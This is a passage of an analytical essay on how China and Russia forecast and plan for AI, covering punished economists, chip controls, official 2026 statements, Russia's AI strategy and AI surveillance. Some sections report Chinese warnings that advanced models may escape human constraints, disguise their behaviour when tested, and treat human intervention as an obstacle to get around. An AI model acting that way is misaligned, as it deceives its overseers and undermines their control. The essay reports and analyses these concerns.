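Economists have faced harsher punishment for speaking out. Zhu Hengpeng was deputy director of the CASS economics institute, part of the system that is supposed to give leaders candid advice. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the authorities had detained him that spring after he criticised Xi's handling of the economy in a private chat group. He had reportedly also alluded to Xi's mortality. That remark may have angered the authorities more than anything he said about the economy, so his case is poor evidence that they punish forecasting.

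At a conference in Washington in December 2024, Gao Shanwen, the chief economist of a state-owned securities firm, said that nobody knew China's true growth rate. He guessed that it had averaged about 2% over the previous two or three years, while the official figure was close to 5%. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Xi Jinping had ordered an investigation and that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public for an unspecified period, though he kept his job.

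Gao's remarks are on record, but the account of Xi's order comes from unnamed sources. Gao was also estimating past growth more than predicting the future, and he may have been wrong. His figures imply that China reported two and a half times its true growth, a far larger exaggeration than the 35% Martinez found for the average autocracy. But he was a respected economist giving a professional estimate, and the reported punishment would discourage others from giving theirs.

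In December 2024 China's securities association also told brokerages to keep their economists' public comments under control. The Ministry of State Security issued a warning that year, which Cowhig titled "No Trash Talking the PRC Economy!" in his translation. The ministry runs China's civilian intelligence service, so economists had good reason to take its warning seriously.

No case as prominent as these two involves a forecast about AI. That is consistent with the open debate about language models, but similar cases may have gone unreported. News of Zhu Hengpeng's detention took about five months to come out, and then through a foreign newspaper. The Wall Street Journal also reported in 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Even if nobody in China were afraid to make forecasts, this would make them worse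 by cutting off informal news from American laboratories.

Chinese AI scientists can disagree more freely than economists, probably because preferring one technical approach to another doesn't imply any criticism of the leadership. Xi's government promises a growth rate every year, so an economist who disputes the figure is accusing it of failure. Scientists may lose some of this protection as AI becomes more central to Xi's programme, as microelectronics became to Honecker's in East Germany. Some AI forecasts are already bad news about the economy too, such as a prediction that AI will put tens of millions of Chinese people out of work.

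### Did planners miss large language models?

Chinese laboratories announced several very large AI models in the two years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Researchers at the time roughly measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Given these earlier models, ChatGPT's release does not by itself show that Chinese planners had backed the wrong kind of AI.

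| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI (United States) | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 260 billion |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | August 2022 | 130 billion |

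The sizes somewhat overstate how powerful the Chinese models were. Wu Dao 2.0 used only part of its network for any one input, so it was not ten times as powerful as GPT-3. But the list does show that people in China were paying attention. The science ministry and the city of Beijing had backed the Beijing Academy of AI. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, ran the state-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory. In 2023, Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao reviewed 26 large Chinese models and found that government, industry and universities had worked together on them.

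National planners gave the subject less emphasis. The 2017 plan included natural language processing, or getting computers to handle human language, as one technology among many. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, only a month earlier. The 2021 five-year plan again listed language alongside images, speech and decision-making. By then GPT-3 was almost a year old, so planners had less excuse for treating language as just another item.

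No one in China foresaw how useful a large language model would become once developers trained it on people's ratings of its answers and opened it to the public. Google didn't foresee this either, although its own engineers had invented the transformer. Fear of Xi can't easily explain an error that one of the richest companies in an open society also made.

Chinese officials were quick to admit that they were behind. In February 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, compared ChatGPT to football, in which everyone dribbles and shoots but few do it as well as Lionel Messi. Two months later, five months after ChatGPT came out, China's Politburo called for attention to general AI and its risks. By comparison, Soviet leaders took seven years to act on Kirillin's advice on small business.

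Political control delayed the public release of Chinese chatbots. Baidu presented its chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after new rules on AI-generated content had come into force. The rules didn't hold back forecasting, but the delay deprived Chinese companies of several months of information about what ordinary users wanted.

### Separating bad forecasts from a shortage of chips

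The United States banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Anyone who blames China's later lag on bad forecasting therefore has to show that the chip ban didn't cause it.

If better methods each year halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's chips will reach each level two years after its rival. A laboratory with as many chips as its rival, but whose government recognised the technology's importance two years too late, will also be two years behind. An outside observer who sees only the gap can't tell whether a shortage of chips or late recognition caused it.

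The timing of China's lag helps separate the effects of a late start from those of a chip shortage. A lag caused by a late start should appear before the chip ban and shrink as spending rises, while one caused by a chip shortage should grow as older chips wear out and new models need more computing power. Chinese companies could still use the chips they had already bought, and Nvidia legally sold them slightly weaker versions until October 2023. The ban therefore explains little of China's lag in early 2023. The late decision to spend heavily and OpenAI's head start in training models on human feedback together explain more of it.

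From 2024 onward the chip shortage mattered much more. Liang said that year that the embargo on advanced chips was a problem for DeepSeek and that money never had been. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China catch up. He spoke for Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese ones, but he agreed with Liang on the importance of chips.

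Later Chinese models also make a large, lasting forecasting error look unlikely. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, according to Zhou Li's essay for the Chang'an Street Reading Club. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, and its developer, Moonshot, built it despite the chip controls. American officials accused Moonshot of training it on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. The Chinese government rejected the charge and added that companies in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. If the accusation is right, Kimi K3 is stronger evidence of its developer's skill at catching up than of foresight.

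The chip controls may also have changed the forecasts, because a country that can't buy enough chips has a reason to believe it won't need them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction both to limits on the industry and to Beijing's policy priorities. Yang Jianlei hoped that the foreign blockade would free China from the Western habit of simply piling up computing power.

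Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds the same bias in China and the United States. In an essay that Thompson quotes, she writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge through robots and experience of the physical world, which suits a country with a large robotics industry. Americans, who have more chips, are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. If she is right, industrial strength influences these forecasts at least as much as censorship does.

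### The official statements of 2026

China allowed some public discussion of superintelligence at the start of 2026. On 9 January the party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, printed a conversation with Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed an international statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

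Government spokesmen talked more about American misuse of AI. In March a defence ministry spokesman said unrestricted military use by the United States could lead to a world like that of the *Terminator* films, according to AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026). In August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster demanded proof that American AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xis visit* said Chinese officials saw models like Anthropic's Mythos as possible offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use Mythos for normal purposes.

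Xi had taken a broader view in a speech to the World AI Conference in July. Chen Zhimin's article in *People's Daily* quotes him calling AI a "trusted tool" that must always remain under human control. Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also opposed using national security as a pretext for restricting AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about the chip controls.

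A much sharper exchange followed in September. On the 10th, a Chinese state news site carried a report from the party newspaper *Global Times* about three Anthropic researchers who feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig translated it. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed.

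State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay appeared the next day in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the Chinese internet. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) counts six principal risks in the essay, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Lee describes the essay as an unusually comprehensive public account from China's security services and notes that political security came first. Chen warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest.

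China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises the other dangers. Chen was worried about hackers who use AI to find weak points in important computer systems, and about foreign spies who collect data with it. He also mentioned careless Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products, foreign restrictions on technology, and weapons guided by algorithms. Nearly every danger in this summary comes from people, many of them foreign, and the summary does not mention AI that pursues its own goals.

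Chen wanted a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, along with more research on where AI was heading. His ministry would be a natural choice to run such a system, but the KGB's experience with RYAN shows that a security service asked to watch for foreign threats will over-report them. Research on AI trends could correct that tendency if scientists outside the ministry did the work and could publish it.

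On 14 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the American calls. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported his answer in English and linked it to the proposed slowdown. Foreign readers could easily conclude that Beijing saw warnings about dangerous AI as scaremongering.

In the Chinese version, Guo's words were closer to "spreading various threat narratives". According to the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik, the question combined the call to slow down with a claim that China's strength in AI could endanger American national security. A report by Zhu and Wang (2026) for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV mentioned only the national security claim. Guo may therefore have meant something narrower, rejecting the idea that China was a threat but not the idea that AI was one.

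Guo was milder on Tuesday, when a journalist again asked how China assessed the risks. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that the "incredible speed" of AI made developing it for good more important, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He didn't endorse a slowdown on either day.

Two months later, on 16 November, the party's leading theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger warning, Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The term usually means AI improving itself faster and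 faster, though some Chinese readers take it more loosely.

Those warnings make up one sentence of a long article, most of which deals with slow international negotiations, poor countries' lack of computing power and American export controls. Qing recommended firm limits, better monitoring and permanent human control, but no slowdown. Qing also proposed that governments begin with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief. That is an odd place to start if humanity's survival is at stake, but it may be the only kind of cooperation that two suspicious governments will accept.

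The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November, so its publication was probably not an editor's oversight. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an institute of the industry ministry, raised similar concerns that month in the national newspaper *Guangming Daily*. He warned that models may disguise their behaviour when they can tell that someone is testing them, and concluded that developers can't build a powerful system first and then rely on outside guardrails to make it safe.

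Fang Binxing, an academician known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, made a related argument in a conference lecture on 20 November. According to *Guangming Online*, he argued that an AI agent can be dangerous without being conscious. If its training gives more weight to reaching its goal than to obeying limits, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and look for a way around it. Fang blamed reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and proposed that no AI should rewrite its own final goals or approve its own upgrades.

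### What do the leaders believe?

The simplest interpretation is that China's leaders still doubt superintelligence. AI Plus rewards adoption, the party's theorists describe AI as a tool, and Chen put political unrest at the top of his list. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing fears people using AI to tear society apart more than it fears rogue machines. Lee writes that Americans argue about safety and speed, while Chinese officials weigh speed against the party's control of information and society. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, also considers the AI race inseparable from the need to preserve party control.

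But a leadership can hold these priorities without doubting superintelligence. It might think AI will be enormously powerful and still worry most about losing office next year. Xi's demand for "human control" doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't specify whose control he means, a question Lee raises.

Others see Chinese views changing. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan considers the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The post also describes Chinese companies talking openly about self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The author's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

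The warnings from Fang and Fan fit that interpretation, as does the latest safety framework from the Cyberspace Administration, which Lee says recognises the danger of losing control of AI. But scientists and a party journal may have changed their positions without Xi changing his. Lee thinks the researchers who study these dangers have far less influence than the security and industry ministries. Some readers also take the *Qiushi* article as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

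It is also possible that public texts reveal very little about what the leaders think. Guo was answering Americans during a trade and technology dispute. Kirillin's secret warning about fuel contradicted what Soviet commentators were telling the public. Lee mentions a report that DeepSeek tests its models for extreme risks without publishing the results. The government could know much about such tests that it never mentions.

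A public statement is evidence of what leaders believe only if they would have been less likely to allow it had they believed something else. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% estimate that China's leaders take superintelligence seriously. Perhaps the foreign ministry had an 80% chance of rejecting an American slowdown if they do, and a 90% chance if they don't. The September "fear-mongering" remark then lowers the estimate only to 28%, because Beijing would probably have rejected the proposal either way. If leaders who take superintelligence seriously had a 50% chance of letting *Qiushi* print its November warning, and sceptical leaders had a 20% chance, the article raises the estimate from 30% to 52%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the article deserves more weight than the remark, though it is still far from proof.

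Actions that require a sacrifice, such as the Soviet Politburo's decision to withhold army trucks from the 1984 harvest, would be better evidence than words. A comparable action in China would be an order to delay a promising model or stop a large training run for safety reasons. None of the 2026 warnings came with such an order, and the government still wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach 90% adoption by 2030.

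## Russia's AI strategy since 2017

On 1 September 2017, at the start of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He also spoke of threats that were hard to predict (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017) and said it was "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly (AIwire, *Putin*, 2017). He said this two months after China published its national AI plan and five years before ChatGPT, so Russia's later weakness in AI can't be explained by its leader thinking the technology was unimportant.

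### The strategy and its revisions

Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy in October 2019. Its goals for 2024 and 2030 are qualitative, according to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). In a separate critique, CSET (2019) found that the strategy had no budget, no means of enforcement and only vague measures of progress. Dedicated funding came with a federal AI project approved in 2021. *National strategy*, on Russia's national AI portal, lists 24.1 billion roubles for the project from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources.

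In November 2023 Putin announced a revision of Russia's AI strategy that would expand research on generative AI and large language models, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He signed it in February 2024. The new text defined "strong artificial intelligence", a term close to AGI, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. The revision also contained numerical targets.

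| Measure | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing power | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
| University graduates in AI per year | About 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Workers with AI skills | 5% | 80% |
| Citizens who trust AI | 55% | 80% |

(An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The target for public trust gives officials a reason to avoid publishing frightening forecasts.

The best-known target was for AI to add 11.2 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030. The government also expected 95% of companies to adopt AI, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*.

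In November 2025 Putin called for a national task force on AI and a plan for introducing generative AI across the economy. A year later he was still asking for a national action plan to be approved. He also proposed updating the strategy "to 2036", as the online newspaper *Vek* (2026) reported, although the 2024 version ran only to 2030. Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* ("Putin: Russia needs to update its national AI strategy to 2036"), lists his four requirements for supporting Russian models:

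- digitise large amounts of reliable data to train them
- let phone users choose between AI models, including Russian ones
- create conditions that speed up adoption and attract investment
- use AI more widely in scientific research.

### How a target becomes a forecast

The office of Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, originally said the gain of 11.2 trillion roubles was "predicted" if there was maximum investment over five years, according to *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln*. Two statements in 2024 omitted this condition. The Institute of the Information Society's report *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* mentioned only a possible effect of up to 11.2 trillion. In February, the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said without qualification that the effect would exceed 10 trillion, according to TRT World's *Russian PM* (2024).

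Officials also disagreed about what the number meant. Chernyshenko's office described the 11.2 trillion roubles as a total, which over five years averages about 2.2 trillion a year, or 1.3% of GDP. Mishustin said AI would add almost 6% to GDP. He was treating the whole sum as one year's gain, since Russia's GDP was roughly 170 trillion roubles at the time and 10 trillion is about 6% of that.

Soviet plans had also served as forecasts, and this can still happen. For example, a hypothetical ministry might oversee 1,000 companies, of which 300 use AI and save 10 million roubles each, or 3 billion in total. To meet the 95% target, officials persuade another 650 to buy chatbot licences that their staff hardly use. An economist then multiplies 950 adopters by 10 million and predicts savings of 9.5 billion. The number of licences is reported accurately, but the forecast is more than three times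 the actual savings.

Reports of success are equally hard to check. Chernyshenko had forecast that AI would generate about 1 trillion roubles for Russian companies by 2025. In February 2024, Mishustin announced that the effect had already reached about that amount. As with China's count of its core AI industry, outsiders have no comparable records to test the figure against.

The long-range figure barely changed. In November 2025 Putin still cited more than 11 trillion roubles by 2030, although the central bank's interest rate had reached 21% in the meantime and made "maximum investment" much less likely. Officials may prefer to leave a target alone even when conditions change, but a forecast should be revised.

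### What Russia has achieved

Russian companies recognised the importance of language models early. The state-controlled bank Sber, the country's largest, released a Russian version of GPT-3 in 2020. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, the search company Yandex published a model with 100 billion parameters, which it had trained for 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 chips.

The gap in computing power then grew much wider. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, took about 25 times as many chip-days to train, on faster chips. By 2025 Yandex was building one of its models on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sber still trained its main models from scratch, and in November 2025 it released an open-weight model with 702 billion parameters. This was a substantial achievement under sanctions, but no Russian model was near the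 top of the main international rankings.

Russia lost legal access to the best chips in 2022, when the United States and its allies restricted exports after the invasion of Ukraine. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also stopped making processors that Russian companies had designed.

Even the official computing target of one exaflop by 2030 was modest. Its starting point of 0.073 exaflops matches the combined score of Russia's seven machines in the world supercomputer ranking. By the ranking's high-precision measure, about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach one exaflop at their theoretical peak. The American company xAI installed 100,000 of them at a single site in 2024, so Russia's national target was about 15% of that site's capacity.

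State spending was also small. The government planned just over 5 billion roubles (about 55 million dollars) of support for AI in 2024. That excludes what Sber and Yandex spent themselves, but it is very little for a country that hoped to gain trillions.

In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT workers had left Russia that year, though 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. Most were not AI researchers, but at the 2030 target of 15,500 AI graduates a year, Russia would need more than six years to train 100,000 people.

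### Sber's advice and official pessimism

Sber has been closely involved in Russian AI policy from the beginning. It led the drafting of the 2019 strategy and helped found the AI Alliance, an industry group. In 2023 Putin asked the alliance, the Academy of Sciences and the government how to give scientists access to supercomputers. Sber has hosted the AI Journey conference since 2019, and Putin traditionally attends, according to Sputnik's *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026) ("Putin proposes updating the national AI strategy to 2036"). At the 2026 conference, seven humanoid robots developed under Sber's leadership danced for him with six actors.

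Sber knows what it costs to train a model, which makes it a better-informed adviser than a ministry that has never built one. But it gains when the government favours Russian models, so it has little reason to tell Putin that Russia should adapt free Chinese models instead, even if that would be cheaper.

Academic forecasters do not clearly offer a rival view. HSE University in Moscow began an AI foresight study in February 2024, at almost the same time as Putin approved the revised strategy, so the study came too late to test the strategy's targets. The university says its foresight work involves choosing preferable scenarios and building a "coordinated position" among leading scientists, whereas pluralistic forecasting would leave their disagreements visible.

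Some official assessments are nevertheless gloomy. The 2024 strategy acknowledged that sanctions had created new challenges, according to the state news agency TASS. In November 2026 Putin called shortages of electricity and electronic components a "bottleneck". He also said AI needed colossal investment with no guaranteed return, and that banks had to take this into account. The newspaper *Izvestia* (2026) summarised his speech as a warning about the risks of falling behind.

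Putin responded to these problems by proposing that the state and private investors build data centres together. On the same day, according to the business newspaper *Vedomosti* (2026), Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said the AI bubble was deflating smoothly and posed no risk of a financial crisis. No one who admitted these problems blamed the strategy or the people who wrote it. Bad news about sanctions is fairly safe to report because foreign governments imposed them.

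### Khodaryonok's warning

The best recent Russian example of a forecast that challenged the leadership is an article unrelated to AI. Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had once worked in the General Staff's main operations department, published it in the *Independent Military Review* on 3 February 2022, three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. Russian Defense Policy (2022), a blog about the Russian military, translated it in full.

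Khodaryonok was answering Russian commentators who expected to win within hours. He wrote that nobody in Ukraine would welcome the army with "bread, salt and flowers", and gave several reasons to expect a long war:

- A good mass strike would destroy 60–70% of its targets, so commanders would have to repeat it many times.
- Russia had at best hundreds of its main precision missiles, and only dozens of one type, for a country the size of France.
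- Air superiority had not brought quick victories in Afghanistan or Chechnya.
- Western countries would send large quantities of weapons, even if they sent no soldiers.
- Large cities would help the weaker side defend itself.

He concluded that there would be no "Ukrainian blitzkrieg" and that a war was not in Russia's interests. He was right about the main points, but less accurate in thinking that guerrilla fighting might spread across all of Ukraine. Regular armies have done most of the fighting. He also thought the West might supply fighter aircraft fairly quickly, but the first F-16s did not arrive until 2024.

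*Breaking Ranks* (Rutland, 2022) describes an open appeal in which Leonid Ivashov, a retired colonel-general and radical nationalist, opposed the war and told Putin to resign. Andrei Kortunov, who ran a Moscow foreign policy institute, wrote in January that war would not benefit Russia under any scenario. Rutland considered Putin averse to risk and hoped he would listen to the sceptics.

Timofeev (2022) argues in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen* that most experts, in Russia and abroad, failed to predict Putin's decision to invade Ukraine but correctly predicted its consequences.

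The authorities did not stop Khodaryonok from publishing his warning, but it had no visible effect on the invasion. In March 2022 a new law made spreading "false information" about the armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison, so similar articles became much more dangerous to write. Khodaryonok still appeared on state television that May and said that Ukraine could arm a million people, according to Daily Maverick (2022). Two days later, on the same programme, he sounded much more optimistic about Russia's chances.

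### What Putin's intelligence services told him

Putin's main source of information on Ukraine was the Fifth Service of the FSB, the KGB's domestic successor. An investigation summarised in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) accused the service's officers of incompetence and of "selling air" instead of reliable information. Miller and Belton drew on intercepted Russian communications for *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed* (first published in The Washington Post, August 2022), which reported that the FSB had assured Moscow that Ukraine's government would fall quickly.

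The same investigation did not settle whether the FSB failed to understand how hard Ukrainians would fight or knew and could not tell Putin. The FSB's own polls showed that many Ukrainians were ready to resist. But *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, found that surveys the FSB commissioned in February 2022 also suggested the country was open to subversion. Officers could therefore have found support for either view in the polling.

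At least some FSB officers seem to have believed their own forecast. Days before the invasion, officers told informants to leave Kyiv but to leave their house keys behind. They would have had little reason to arrange accommodation if they had secretly expected the plan to fail.

The foreign intelligence service was more hesitant. According to RUSI research reported in BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, its head told Putin that the services needed more time and asked him to delay the invasion, but Putin refused. Putin therefore heard some doubt directly, although asking for more time is not the same as predicting defeat.

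Secrecy probably did further damage. RazomUA's *The Guardian and the CIA* reports a CIA assessment that very few civilian officials knew about the war plan. Economists and diplomats can't give a useful forecast of a war they don't know their government is planning.

Roger McDermott doubts that missing information was the main problem. In RUSI's *Did Russia's General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?*, he argues that senior officers probably knew of the public warnings and must have considered a long war in their own planning. He infers this without access to those plans. McDermott partly blames poor FSB intelligence, but also Putin's earlier military successes, which encouraged Putin to underestimate Ukraine. Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld (2023), in *The autocrat's intelligence paradox*, hold Putin responsible for an intelligence system that is poorly able to assess information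 dispassionately, and consider this typical of autocracies.

Western intelligence failures make it less clear that fear explains Russia's misjudgment of the war in Ukraine. According to a Guardian account based on interviews with more than 100 insiders and reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026), American and British intelligence predicted the invasion but wrongly assumed that Russia would win quickly, while other European services refused to believe that it would invade at all. Fear may have kept the FSB from correcting Putin's most important error, which was to expect a quick victory, but analysts with no reason to fear him made the same error.

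It is also unclear whether anyone in Moscow was punished for being wrong. Early reports said the head of the Fifth Service, Sergei Beseda, was under house arrest. But in an interview with the Russian security expert Andrei Soldatov, RFE/RL noted that American officials had seen no evidence that Putin had held anyone accountable.

### Sanctions, money and emigration

Russia's position in AI is easy to explain without assuming a mistaken forecast about the technology. Its companies were training large language models before ChatGPT was released, but they then lost access to chips and many skilled workers. A more accurate forecast of AI progress would not have made up for either loss. Russia's economy is also much smaller than that of the United States or China, so it would probably have trailed both even in peacetime.

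Limited funds explain less about Russia's AI strategy than they seem to, because the government chooses how to spend them. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia's 2019 AI strategy had no budget, and the federal project that followed received 24.1 billion roubles. Either he didn't fully believe his own forecast or other things mattered more to him. An optimistic report on AI's economic benefits could have made larger spending seem unnecessary, but there is no direct evidence of this.

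The shortages of chips and people also had a political cause, since the 2022 sanctions and much of the emigration followed from the invasion of Ukraine. A bad forecast about Ukraine may therefore have harmed Russian AI more than any bad forecast about AI, but only if better advice would have changed Putin's decision. He invaded even though Ivashov had publicly warned him to expect heavy sanctions and losses.

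## AI as a replacement for candid officials

Putin's picture of Ukraine came largely from intelligence officers who had reasons to tell him what he hoped to hear. A ruler who distrusts such officials can try to get information from cameras, sensors and software instead. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, sees this as a strong motive in Beijing, where Party leaders want to watch events anywhere in the country directly, before local officials can play down a riot or exaggerate a success.

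China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, or one for every two citizens. Cities bought their systems from different firms, and many couldn't exchange data, so the government has spent fifteen years connecting them. Two regional networks, around Beijing and Shanghai, now cover about a fifth of the population, but news from Tibet still reaches the government through layers of bureaucrats.

Weber explains what the leaders hope for but doesn't measure whether their information has improved. Air pollution provides a better test.

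### Taking measurements out of officials' hands

Chinese cities used to measure their own air pollution, and local officials could underreport it to protect their careers. In the early 2010s the central government installed automatic monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone and three colleagues, compares each city's figures just before and just after the day it switched. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, jumped by 35% and stayed higher. The air can't have become that much dirtier on exactly those days, so officials had been underreporting.

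Some officials then interfered with the monitors. In Xi'an in 2016, environmental officials stuffed cotton yarn into the air intakes to lower the readings, and a court later convicted them. But blocking a monitor takes more effort than writing down a false number, and it leaves evidence.

Automation helps much less when a local official still has to enter the data. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes how, when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, local authorities didn't use the system, punished a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like illness, and kept reporting "no new cases" until important political meetings were over.

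Pollution also differs from public opinion because the air is equally dirty whether or not anyone complains. A ruler who uses software to learn what people think has to rely on what they are willing to say or write.

### The digital dictator's dilemma

The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that repression spoils the data AI learns from. Frightened citizens censor themselves or pretend to agree with the government, so their posts show little real dissent. An earlier summary of the study, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), called this the "digital dictator's dilemma", after the problem Wintrobe described.

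Two commentaries explain how Yang tested the argument: Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, and Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*. The experiment worked roughly like this:

1. Yang collected 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. They dated from the start of the pandemic, before companies had to censor certain posts about it.
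2. He obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was, and scored the posts with it.
3. He simulated different amounts of self-censorship and measured how well AI performed when it learned from the resulting data.
4. He simulated a crisis in which people stopped hiding their opinions.
5. He tried to repair the AI with more Weibo posts, and then with posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter.

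Accuracy fell as self-censorship rose, and it fell further during the crisis, when a government would most need the system. Farrell describes the improvement from extra Weibo data as negligible. The Twitter posts helped significantly because people had written them beyond the reach of Chinese censors, but the AI remained much less accurate than one trained on uncensored posts.

More data doesn't help if citizens hide their views. Suppose 10% of citizens are angry with the government, but nine in ten of them post something harmless instead. Only 1% of posts will then be angry. A program that counts angry posts in a sample of 10,000 will estimate public anger at about 1%, give or take 0.2 points. With a million posts, the margin shrinks to 0.02 points, which gives the ruler more reason to trust an estimate that is still about 1% when the true figure is 10%.

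Yang's experiment mainly measured how well AI could censor posts, so it is less direct evidence of how well AI could report public opinion. The early-pandemic posts were also an imperfect standard of honesty, because Chinese users had lived with censorship for decades and many were probably already cautious. Newer language models, trained on huge amounts of foreign and Chinese text, may recognise euphemisms that 2023 models missed, but they still can't count complaints that people never wrote down.

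Chinese censors still rely on human judgement. Software does the initial filtering and people decide the unclear cases, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026). Chinese users keep inventing puns and coded phrases, and foreign workers hired to label such posts often lack the cultural knowledge to understand them. Law is an exiled Hong Kong activist with an interest in encouraging dissidents, but *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) also found a difference between software and people. The commercial Chinese censorship system it studied made noticeably different choices from human censors and was strongest at profiling users.

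### The calibration dilemma

Governments also use AI to look for individual opponents. The software usually gives each person a risk score, and someone must set the threshold at which the police act. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this choice the "calibration dilemma". Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may become angry at the government.

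Suppose a city of one million people contains 100 real threats to the regime. Its system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 real threats and 9,999 innocent people, or 10,089 people in all. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is a threat. Changing the threshold would produce results like these:

| Threshold | Real threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
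|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The same system does far better when the police already have suspects. If they check 1,000 people of whom 100 are threats, the system at its middle threshold flags 90 threats and 9 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore accept that AI is good at identifying known people, but criticize systems that search whole populations.

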